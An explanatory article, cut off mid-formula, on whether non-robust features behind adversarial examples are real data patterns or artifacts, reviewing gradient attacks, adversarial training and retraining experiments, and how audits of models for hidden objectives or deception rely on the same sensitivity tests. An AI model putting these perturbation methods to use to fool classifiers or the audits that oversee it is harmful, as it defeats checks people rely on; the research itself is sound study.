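# Are Non-Robust Features Real Model Concepts or Artifacts That Auditors Should Discount?

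## Adversarial examples and the auditor's question

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly. The changes were almost invisible, but AlexNet then labelled every one an ostrich. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) finds that current models that answer questions about pictures are still vulnerable to attacks on their image-processing part alone.

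Researchers disagree about what a model responds to in an adversarially altered image. Some think the alteration contains real patterns that people don't see but that predict the right label across ordinary images. Others think the model is simply malfunctioning. The dispute matters to auditors, who examine a model's internals or behaviour to judge what it represents and whether it is safe. Anthropic, an AI developer, describes an alignment audit as a search beneath a model's apparent behaviour for hidden objectives. Several of the tools for this search rely on the same mathematics as adversarial attacks and find the same invisible patterns. An auditor then has to decide whether those patterns are findings about the model or noise.

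### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes an image x as a list of numbers and outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier takes 3,072 numbers and outputs ten logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

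Each layer between the image and the logits computes a new list of numbers, its activations, from the list before it. If g(x) is the list of activations in the penultimate (second-to-last) layer, then each logit is a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant, z_k = w_k · g(x) + b_k. Everything the network extracts from the image to compute the logits must therefore be in g(x). For this reason, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, treat the penultimate activations as the features that a deep classifier uses.

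Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. With the weights held fixed, the same calculus gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value in the image, and it gives the direction of change to the image that raises the loss fastest.

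### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of an ostrich. Digital images commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by at most eight levels, about 3 percent of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This kind of budget caps the change to each value separately (the ℓ∞ norm). The other common kind caps the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm).

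*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single weighted sum, w · x, to explain why such small changes can fool a model. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 8/255, it grows by 4.8. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by about 0.09, because they mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this contrast in a classifier of handwritten digits. It got 51 percent right when random noise made the digits hardly readable to a person, but none right with adversarial changes a small fraction of that size.

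### Projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their argument into an attack with one step: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then move every value by ε according to the gradient's sign. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the iterated version, projected gradient descent, the standard tool. Its update rule is

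x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) ),

where L is the loss, y the correct label, α the step size and Π the projection, which returns any value that has strayed outside the budget to the budget's edge.

Suppose one colour value in an image starts at 120, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. The attack begins at a random point within the budget, say 123. The gradient there shows that a higher value would raise the loss, so the attack moves to 125. All the other values have moved too, so it computes the gradient again at the new image and goes to 127. The next step would reach 129, which is over the budget, so the projection pulls it back to 128. Mądry and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR-10, with seven steps during training and twenty for their hardest test. The procedure is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the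 loss itself. To push an image towards a chosen wrong class, the attacker lowers the loss for that class instead.

A gradient-based attack may not find the image with the highest loss within the budget. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, and no restart reached a much higher loss. This is decent evidence that the attack finds about the highest loss that gradient methods can reach, though there may be rare points with higher loss that these methods miss.

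### Adversarial training and transfer

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For every batch of images the attack first searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

An adversarially trained model is called a robust model, and one trained only on ordinary data is called a standard model. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 model had 96.2 percent accuracy on ordinary images and 0.0 percent under an ℓ2 attack with a radius of 0.5. The paper's adversarially trained model scored 90.8 and 70.4 percent. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, and the robustness it provides is partial. The robust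 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3 percent accuracy on clean images and 45.8 percent against the twenty-step attack at 8/255.

Adversarial examples also transfer between models, so an image altered to fool one often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found this between networks of different designs, and even between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. Digits altered to fool one small network caused a 20.3 percent error rate on a smaller one, while larger random noise caused no errors. In the other direction, the rate was 6.6 percent. A fault peculiar to one set of weights should not transfer at all, so even this uneven transfer was an early hint that some of these patterns belong to the data.

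### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues made the hint precise for the case of two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature could be how furry an image looks, or a sum of pixel values that nobody has a word for.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

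E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

A feature is useful if its product with the label, averaged over the data, is at least ρ. The product is positive whenever the feature's sign matches the label, so a useful feature correlates with the correct answer.

A feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here the average must still be at least γ after an attacker changes each image, within the budget, in the way that hurts the feature most. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test by a clear margin but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Its worst-case average is negative, so small changes can turn evidence for the right class into evidence for the wrong one.

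Linear features show how this happens. If f(x) = w · x + c, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers y · f(x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ignoring the limits of the pixel range. Take two features with the same usefulness, 0.5, at ε = 8/255. If the absolute weights of the first sum to 10, its worst-case average is 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19, so it is robust. If those of the second sum to 40, its worst-case average is 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75, so it is non-robust. Because every feature has variance 1, features that detect faint patterns, along which natural images hardly vary, need large weights. Standard training doesn't favor either of these two features, because any useful feature lowers its loss.

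Ilyas and colleagues concede a gap in the definitions. If a robust, useful feature is added to a useless quantity that tiny input changes can alter greatly, the sum may count as useful and non-robust even though nothing predictive in it is fragile. They argue that their experiments exclude such cases. The definitions also depend on a perturbation budget that people choose. Both formulas describe a function and a dataset, with no reference to a model. In what follows, a model *has* a feature if it computes that function and uses the result.

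### Three audit tools that read directions

Feature visualization starts from an arbitrary image and uses gradient ascent to increase one unit's activation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the update as x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where f is the activation and η is the step size. The auditor looks at the final image to learn what the unit detects. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses such images this way, to show the concepts that neurons encode.

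An ascent-based counterfactual method changes a real image to raise the probability of another class, within a limit on the size of the change, until the model's prediction changes. The auditor interprets the difference between the original and changed images as the reason for the decision. Augustin and colleagues give the example of how an X-ray would have to look for the diagnosis to be different.

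A steering vector is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's activations while it runs. It is usually the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. If adding it changes the model's behaviour, the auditor takes the vector to represent whatever distinguishes the two sets. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing audit methods, that is honesty versus deception. In the bias audits in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026), it is gender.

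All of this evidence has the same form. The auditor measures a number s, such as an activation, a class probability, or the probability of a certain reply. Moving a small distance λ along a direction v, in pixels or in activations, changes s by about λ v · ∇s. Visualization and counterfactuals take v from the gradient, while steering takes it from the contrast between prompts. In both cases, the auditor observes that s is sensitive to v and concludes that v means something.

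Projected gradient descent easily produces directions that pass the same sensitivity test. A counterfactual of the kind Augustin and colleagues use has the same formula as a targeted attack, and on a standard model it looks like one, because confidence rises sharply while the image gains only fine-grained noise. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) also notes that attacks and counterfactual explanations share the goal of flipping the prediction. An auditor therefore cannot use sensitivity alone to decide which directions to believe.

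### Three questions in one

Much of the argument over non-robust features runs together questions that have separate answers.

*Is the pattern in the data?* This question is about images and labels, and the measure is usefulness in the sense above. No fact about a particular network answers it, although researchers often use networks to extract the pattern.

*Does this model use it?* This question is about one set of weights. A given model may not use a predictive pattern that exists in the data. In the toy networks of Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, adversarial training removed exactly the features that Elimadi had planted as non-robust. A model can also be sensitive to changes that don't involve any predictive pattern. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call an adversarial example an "adversarial bug" if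 it neither adds nor removes any predictive pattern of the data and works through a blind spot of one trained model.

Whether a feature is a concept a person could name depends partly on the people looking at it. Szegedy and colleagues picked random directions in a network's activation space and collected the images that scored highest along each. The images in each set appeared to have as much in common as those that most strongly activated single units. A direction can therefore look meaningful without any evidence that it has a special role in the network. Conversely, Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods that force explanations to look natural hide patterns the model uses.

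Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features are real regularities that standard models learn because they predict the label. They predict it well enough that a network trained only on images relabelled to match their adversarial changes can classify ordinary images. Crawford and colleagues hold that this explains only some adversarial examples, and that others are bugs of a single model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe non-robust features as shortcuts that help in supervised training, where a model learns from labelled examples, but lose most of their usefulness under other training methods. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the attacks to interference between features that a network packs into too few dimensions.

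These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues mainly dispute what should count as a useful feature. They require it to work across training methods, while Ilyas and colleagues require only that it predict the label. Gorton and Lewis focus on what happens inside the network during an attack. Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that non-robust features may not be the only cause of adversarial examples, and Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and non-robust features to lie on a continuum, so a single altered image may contain some of each.

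## The case that non-robust features are real

If Ilyas and colleagues are right that standard models learn patterns invisible to people, and learn them because they predict the label, then adversarial examples are a by-product of something the model has learned correctly.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a set of replies to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) contrast two situations that would look the same to an attacker. In "World 1", a model puts a large weight on a function of the image that does not predict the label on new images, and the attack exploits that mistake. In "World 2", the attack changes functions that do predict the label. A second network can distinguish the two if it trains only on adversarial examples, each labelled with the class the attack aimed for, and is then tested on ordinary images. It would fail in World 1 because it would have learned a useless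 function, but in World 2 it should get many of the images right.

### Filtering a dataset through a model

Ilyas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they rebuilt CIFAR-10 so that, as far as possible, only the features of one chosen model still predicted the label. They took an image x with label y and picked another training image x₀ at random. They then changed x₀ by gradient descent until the chosen model's penultimate activations nearly matched those for x:

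minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, starting from x_r = x₀.

The result x_r gets the label y. Because x₀ was chosen independently of y, whatever is left of x₀ should not predict y, while the features in g should predict it about as well as before. This assumes that the descent does not change any other features, which Ilyas and colleagues could not check directly.

The procedure produces a "robust dataset" when g comes from a robust model and a "non-robust dataset" when g comes from a standard model. Images in the non-robust dataset still look mostly like x₀, so they appear mislabelled. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that new networks classified correctly, with and without an ℓ2 attack.

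| Training | No attack | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, on CIFAR-10 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Standard, on the robust dataset | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Standard, on the non-robust dataset | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The most important result is in the third row, where a network that was never attacked during training withstood the weaker attack on almost half of the test images. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the usual training algorithm and network design can't fully explain adversarial examples, since the same algorithm and design produced a fairly robust network once the data changed. Networks with a different design from the source model gave the same results, so the altered images don't simply encode the source model's weights.

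Still, 48 percent is well short of 82 percent. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. Their network, trained on the supposedly robust images, kept 42.2 percent accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0 percent at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6 percent. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that the network relearned from those images. The filter evidently weakens these features without removing them, so the experiment shows that the data influence robustness but doesn't cleanly separate robust features from non-robust ones.

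### Training on wrong labels

The main experiment is the test for World 2. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50, a common image-classification network, on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class t, ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the ResNet-50 predict t, and stored the altered image with the label t. They limited each image's total change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, which is about two levels out of 255 per colour value if spread evenly over all 3,072 values.

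For the random-label dataset, they chose t at random from all the classes, so an image's visible content did not predict its label. For the fixed-label dataset, they always chose the next class in the list, so every frog was labeled "horse" and every horse "ship". They then trained new networks on each dataset and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. They did the same with restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 part in 2026.

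| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Fixed-label | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The fixed-label scores are lower than the random-label scores, but they are much harder to explain away. In the fixed-label dataset, visible content perfectly predicts a wrong training label, so a network that learned to label frog-like images "horse" would misclassify nearly every ordinary frog. Robust features therefore push the test score towards zero, below the 10 percent that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, and the correct answers have to come from the perturbations.

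Ilyas and colleagues checked this by scoring the same network against the shifted labels. Its predictions matched the true class on 43.7 percent of test images and the shifted class on 16.2 percent. They also rebuilt the fixed-label dataset with perturbations made against a robust model, whose predictions rarely change under such small perturbations. A network trained on that version learned the visible rule, matching the true class on 5.8 percent of images and the shifted class on 65.5 percent. The two datasets paired images with labels in the same way and differed only in the perturbations.

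The effect also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set collected by other researchers, where accuracy was 55 percent for random labels and 44 percent for fixed labels. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, used a different network design and got 77.1 percent for random labels and 42.8 percent for fixed labels on CIFAR-10. The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Their fixed-label accuracy rose to 51.5 percent with ℓ∞ perturbations and fell to 16.8 percent with perturbations of only a few pixels. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, fixed-label accuracy was ten points lower than in the original but still more than three times chance.

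CIFAR-10 is cleaner evidence than restricted ImageNet because its classes are equal in size. Restricted ImageNet's nine groups combine 203 of ImageNet's original categories, and 118 of those are dogs. If the test images are spread evenly over the categories, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58 percent, not far below 64.4 percent. The fixed-label scheme makes this shortcut unlikely, because it gives every dog image another label, so "dog" is rarely a label in training.

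### Leakage from robust features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features can still carry some signal in the random-label experiment. An attack with a small budget can shift a robust feature slightly, though it can't reverse it. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. Random labels are initially uncorrelated with the feature. The attack then moves each image's feature by 0.1 towards its new label, so the average of t · f, the new label times the feature, becomes 0.1. This signal is weak, but a network that learned the feature from it would classify ordinary cats and dogs perfectly.

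To measure the leak, Goh took ten features from a robust linear model of CIFAR-10 and trained a linear classifier on those features alone, using the random-label dataset. The classifier reached 23.5 percent accuracy on the ordinary test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88 percent, but that figure matches the restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3 percent, so robust features could account for more than a third of it. The 23.5 percent is a lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might leak more.

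Using fixed labels closes the loophole. In the cat-and-dog example, with the two labels swapped, the average of t · f is −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, so a classifier trained on the feature still learns the wrong answer. As expected, Goh's classifier scored 6.81 percent on the fixed-label dataset, below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly drive most of the fixed-label result, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed that dataset partly to deal with leakage. The random-label score is better read as evidence that networks can learn from perturbations of some kind.

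### Which functions count as non-robust features

A second comment, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, asks what these features might look like. For a linear feature with weights a, under an ℓ2 attack, the worst-case usefulness is

E[y f(x)] − ε ‖a‖ / s,

where s is the standard deviation of a · x over the data. Goh used this formula to plot the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs. Fine-grained directions were less robust than coarse ones, but they were also less useful. No single direction stood out as both useful and non-robust.

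Goh then built such features by combining directions. One construction sums many weak, fragile features. If 100 uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.05 with the label, their sum, rescaled to variance 1, has a correlation of 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues have something close to this in mind, in which many weak pieces of evidence are useful together.

The other construction illustrates a gap that Ilyas and colleagues concede in their definitions. Let r be a robust feature with usefulness 0.9, and let u be an unrelated, useless quantity that an attacker can move by 2. The mixture f = 0.8r + 0.6u has usefulness 0.72. By moving u alone, the attacker can lower that usefulness by 1.2, to −0.48. The useful feature f therefore counts as non-robust only because it includes u.

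The fixed-label result shows that this cannot be the full explanation. An attack on f would change u and leave r almost unchanged. A new network trained on the attacked images would learn to associate r with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues make this argument in their reply, and it is sound.

### Learning from a model's errors

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that networks can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, to 63.1 percent test accuracy, then used it to label the training images and discarded every image it labelled correctly. This left 18,768 unaltered images, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7 percent accuracy on the ordinary test set.

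Another version of the experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. A digit classifier labelled the clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels recognised 91.04 percent of real digits. Wallace interprets these results as distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Wrong labels still carry information about the model that produced them, and on this reading the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of distillation.

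Engstrom and colleagues accept most of that. Their results hold across network designs, so the second network can't be copying weights and must be recovering the first network's features. If those features were useless on new images, the second network would be useless on them too. They suggest that Wallace's half-trained network may have associated green backgrounds with frogs, and so labeled a horse on grass as a frog. The new network could then learn the same real association.

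But a green background is a robust feature. Wallace's experiment shows that features can pass from one model to another through errors, but it doesn't separate robust features from non-robust ones. It also doesn't make the perturbations in the fixed-label dataset unnecessary. Wallace's labels depend on the features a model detected in each image, whereas the labels in the fixed-label dataset follow a rule. Without informative perturbations, a network would learn that rule, as it did when the perturbations came from a robust model.

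Distillation on its own is no evidence that the data contain anything predictive. For the smallest example, Wallace assigned random labels to 32 random points in a plane, trained a small network to fit them, and made adversarial examples from the points. A second network trained on those examples classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. The labels had no pattern, so the adversarial examples must have carried what the first network had memorised. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the evidence for predictive features comes from the test images. Neither network had trained on those images, so memorised labels would not help classify them.

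*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a geometric explanation that doesn't rely on hidden patterns. It models natural images as a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. The network's decision boundary stays close to the sheet, passing a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. An attack moves each cat down by 2ε, across the boundary, so the network labels it "guacamole". It moves each guacamole image up by 2ε, so the network labels it "cat". A second network trained on the shifted images with their new labels can separate them with a boundary ε above the lowered cats and ε below the raised guacamole. This is the same boundary as the first network's, so the second network classifies ordinary cats and guacamole correctly.

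On this account, the attack changes an image's height above the sheet. All natural images have the same height, so height predicts nothing and isn't a useful feature. This makes the account a real rival, but it doesn't explain why the second network learns a boundary that follows the sheet. The network could separate its training images by visible content alone, since everything that looks like a cat is now labeled "guacamole".

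### Transfer between architectures

The transfer of adversarial examples between models was already some evidence that some of these patterns belong to the data. To test a more specific prediction, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label dataset made with the ResNet-50 and recorded how well each did on ordinary test images. They also trained standard models of the same five designs on normal data and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them.

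Designs that learned more from the fixed-label dataset were also easier to fool with transferred adversarial examples. The same held when a transfer counted as successful only if the other model gave the attacker's chosen class. We would expect this if some designs are better than others at picking up the patterns that the ResNet-50 uses. Five designs can't establish much of a trend, but Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, provided further evidence with adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach a new network useful features.

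### A two-number example

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem simple enough to solve exactly, in which the two classes are bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. When the coordinates are independent, each weight is the coordinate's mean divided by its variance.

Let an "image" consist of two independent numbers. The first, x₁, has mean y and standard deviation 1, where y is +1 or −1. The second, x₂, has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. The difference between the classes is ten times smaller in x₂, but the noise is twenty times smaller, so x₂ is the better evidence. The weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40, and the classifier computes

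s = x₁ + 40x₂.

For the positive class, s has mean 1 + 4 = 5 and variance 1 + 4 = 5. The mean is 2.24 standard deviations above zero, so accuracy is about 98.7 percent.

An attacker who shifts each number by 0.2 in the harmful direction lowers s by 0.2 × 41 = 8.2, so the mean of s falls from 5 to −3.2 and accuracy drops to about 8 percent. The same attack would lower the accuracy of a classifier that used only x₁ from 84 to 79 percent. With both features rescaled to variance 1, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.71 and a worst-case value of 0.57, while x₂ has a usefulness of 0.89 and a worst-case value of −0.89. The non-robust feature, x₂, is therefore more useful than x₁, and the most accurate classifier depends on it heavily.

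The attack succeeds because a shift of 0.2 uses the same amount of the attacker's budget for either feature, but is a fifth of a standard deviation for x₁ and four standard deviations for x₂. Nothing is wrong with the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given total variance, their attacker can cause the least extra loss when the variance is the same in every direction, so that shifts of equal size are also equal in standard deviations.

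They also work out what adversarial training does here. It learns the true mean μ but replaces the covariance Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. The formula inflates small variances most. If 1/λ is 0.1, the variance assigned to x₁ rises from 1 to 1.19, while that of x₂ rises from 0.0025 to 0.117. The weights go from (1, 40) to about (0.84, 0.85). Ordinary accuracy falls to about 86 percent, and accuracy under the same attack rises to about 76. That is the usual trade between accuracy and robustness, and in this case it comes from ignoring good evidence. The proof covers a simplified attacker and becomes exact only in many dimensions, so these figures are just an illustration.

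Adversarial training also brings the gradient closer to the line between the class means, which points along (1, 0.1). The standard classifier's gradient, (1, 40), is 83 degrees away from that line, and the robust classifier's is about 40 degrees away. Ilyas and colleagues offer this closer alignment as the reason robust models' gradients look more meaningful to people.

The fixed-label experiment also works in this toy model. We shift every example by 0.2 in both coordinates towards the opposite class, t = −y, and label it t. The mean of x₁ is now −0.8t, which still points to the original class, while the mean of x₂ has crossed zero to 0.1t and matches the new label. The best weights for this training set are (−0.8, 40). They give about 93 percent accuracy on ordinary data, although every training example had the wrong label.

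An example like this shows only that the mechanism is coherent. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) warns against extending such results to photographs. It shows that on a simple Gaussian problem, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered its training data so that almost all of it is mislabelled. This does not happen with CIFAR-10.

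### Why perturbations can teach a network

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki set out to prove that networks can learn from perturbations, beginning with a network that has one hidden layer and two classes. They assumed that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two is close to zero. In that case the trained network has a linear decision boundary, and the perturbation that pushes an image towards class t is

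η = ε t · Σ λ_k y_k x_k / ‖Σ λ_k y_k x_k‖,

where x_k and y_k are the training images and their labels and the λ_k are positive weights. What looks like noise is the images of one class added together, minus the images of the other.

A second network trained on the perturbed images then has a boundary with two parts. One comes from the mislabelled pictures, and the other is ε times the first network's score, up to a constant. When the target labels are random, the mislabelled pictures largely cancel out. For a test image that slightly resembles many training images, the part from the mislabelled pictures shrinks like 1/N with the number of training images N, while the part from the perturbations shrinks like 1/√N, so the two networks agree on that image when N is large enough. They may disagree on a test image that closely resembles just a few training images.

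With fixed labels, the pictures don't cancel in this way. Kumano and colleagues handle that case by assuming that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features, an assumption they take from earlier experiments. So this proof gives little independent support to the fixed-label result, which most needs explaining. The proof also requires perturbations much smaller than those used in practice.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed several of these restrictions. Its second proof holds for any distribution of data and for an ordinary one-step gradient attack. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, plus a remainder that matters less as the number of input dimensions grows. The two networks agree on an input if their approximate scores have the same sign and are both far enough from zero. The general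 form of the theorem allows any target labels.

The analysis by Kumano and colleagues is limited to very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and the features it passes on are the raw training images. They acknowledge that deep networks capture higher-level features, which their analysis leaves out.

Both proofs concern how information passes from one network to another, and they don't show that the information is useful. One test of the earlier theory used random noise as images and labelled it at random, so the first network could only memorise the labels. A second network still recovered about 99 percent of those labels from perturbations added to fresh noise. The perturbations carried memorised labels, as they did with Wallace's 32 points.

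Kumano and colleagues also applied this method to real data. They made perturbations with a classifier of real digits, added them to random noise, and trained a new network on the result. The network had never seen a digit, but it classified 28 to 33 percent of MNIST digits correctly, depending on the type of perturbation. The same experiment with images of clothes gave 26 to 30 percent. The perturbations must have carried class patterns without an underlying picture, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an attack only moves an image off a sheet. With CIFAR-10, however, the new networks did no better than chance. Kumano and colleagues suspect that noise is too unlike photographs for a network trained on it to learn anything that transfers.

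### What follows about data and about models

The fixed-label experiments show that CIFAR-10 contains patterns that a tiny change can add to an image and that predict the class of images no network in the experiment trained on. But the 43.7 percent score doesn't measure how useful these patterns are, because misleading robust features lowered it and the perturbations contained only what one ResNet-50 responded to.

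The experiments establish that this ResNet-50 has some non-robust features, because the perturbations that changed its predictions also taught other networks something true about ordinary images. They don't establish how much of its 95.3 percent accuracy depends on those features. Most test images can't require them, since the robust model reached 90.8 percent while relying on them far less. In the fixed-label dataset, an attack had strengthened the non-robust features in every image beyond their natural strength in ordinary photographs, so the result of 43.7 against 16.2 percent doesn't show that networks prefer them.

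The evidence is also an average over tens of thousands of perturbations, so it doesn't show what any single one contains. An auditor who finds an invisible direction in a model has no grounds for dismissing it just because it is invisible, but would still have to measure whether it predicts the label on ordinary images before counting it as a non-robust feature.

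## The case that they are artifacts

The fixed-label result is an average over tens of thousands of perturbations, so some of them could fool a network without containing anything predictive. Critics have made two separate arguments against treating adversarial patterns as real features. The first is that some adversarial directions are specific to one set of trained weights, so a second network trained on the same data would not respond to them. The second is that non-robust features, although many networks share them, are shortcuts that networks learn under only one way of training.

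### Examples that fool only one network

Nakkiran set out to build adversarial examples that work on one network and no other. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the network's loss for a wrong class t. Nakkiran's attack lowers a sum of two losses,

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y),

where f is the network under attack, y is the correct class, and the f_i are ten more networks of the same design, trained from other random starting weights. The first term pushes the image until f answers t. The second term penalises any change that makes the other ten networks doubt the correct answer. Suppose the attack is turning a dog into a plane and begins to add sky blue. The ten networks also associate blue with planes, so the second term works against that part of the change.

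Nakkiran used ResNet-18s, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, and tested the altered images on a freshly trained network that was not used in the attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both kinds of attack. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 and the ℓ2 radius was 2.5. The table gives all results in percent.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a fresh network | Retrained network matches true class | Retrained network matches shifted class |
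|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new attack fools its target about as often as the ordinary one but almost never fools another network. A network trained on the resulting images learns the visible rule, such as labeling frogs as "horses", but learns nothing useful from the perturbations.

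However, the low scores in the fourth column are partly a result of the method. The second loss term rewards changes that strengthen the evidence for the original class, and in a fixed-label dataset that evidence always comes with the wrong label. Random labels give a cleaner control because the evidence for the original class then has no relation to the label. When Crawford and colleagues used random labels, their network reached 11.3 percent on ordinary test images, barely above guessing, compared with 62.0 percent for ordinary attacks. With fixed labels, it reached 7.8 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for ordinary attacks.

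Nakkiran also built a dataset with nothing fragile to learn, on any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier that responds to overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then altered its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. Nakkiran attributes the loss of robustness to the network learning the right boundary early and then bending it sharply around the mislabelled images, which leaves steep slopes everywhere.

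Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that an attacker could still use the features even if every bug were removed. They also pointed out that the examples that did not transfer to other models were also ineffective as training data, as their account predicts. Nakkiran concludes that the standard attack mostly finds features, but that anyone who searches for bugs will find many.

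### Measuring what other networks see

Nakkiran's attack shows that bugs exist but not how often an ordinary attack produces one. To estimate that, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design, data and procedure as the attacked network, changing only the random seed. They averaged the four networks' output probabilities and asked how much this average moved when the attacked image replaced the clean one. Their score is

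score = JS( F(x), F(x′) ) / ρ(y, t),

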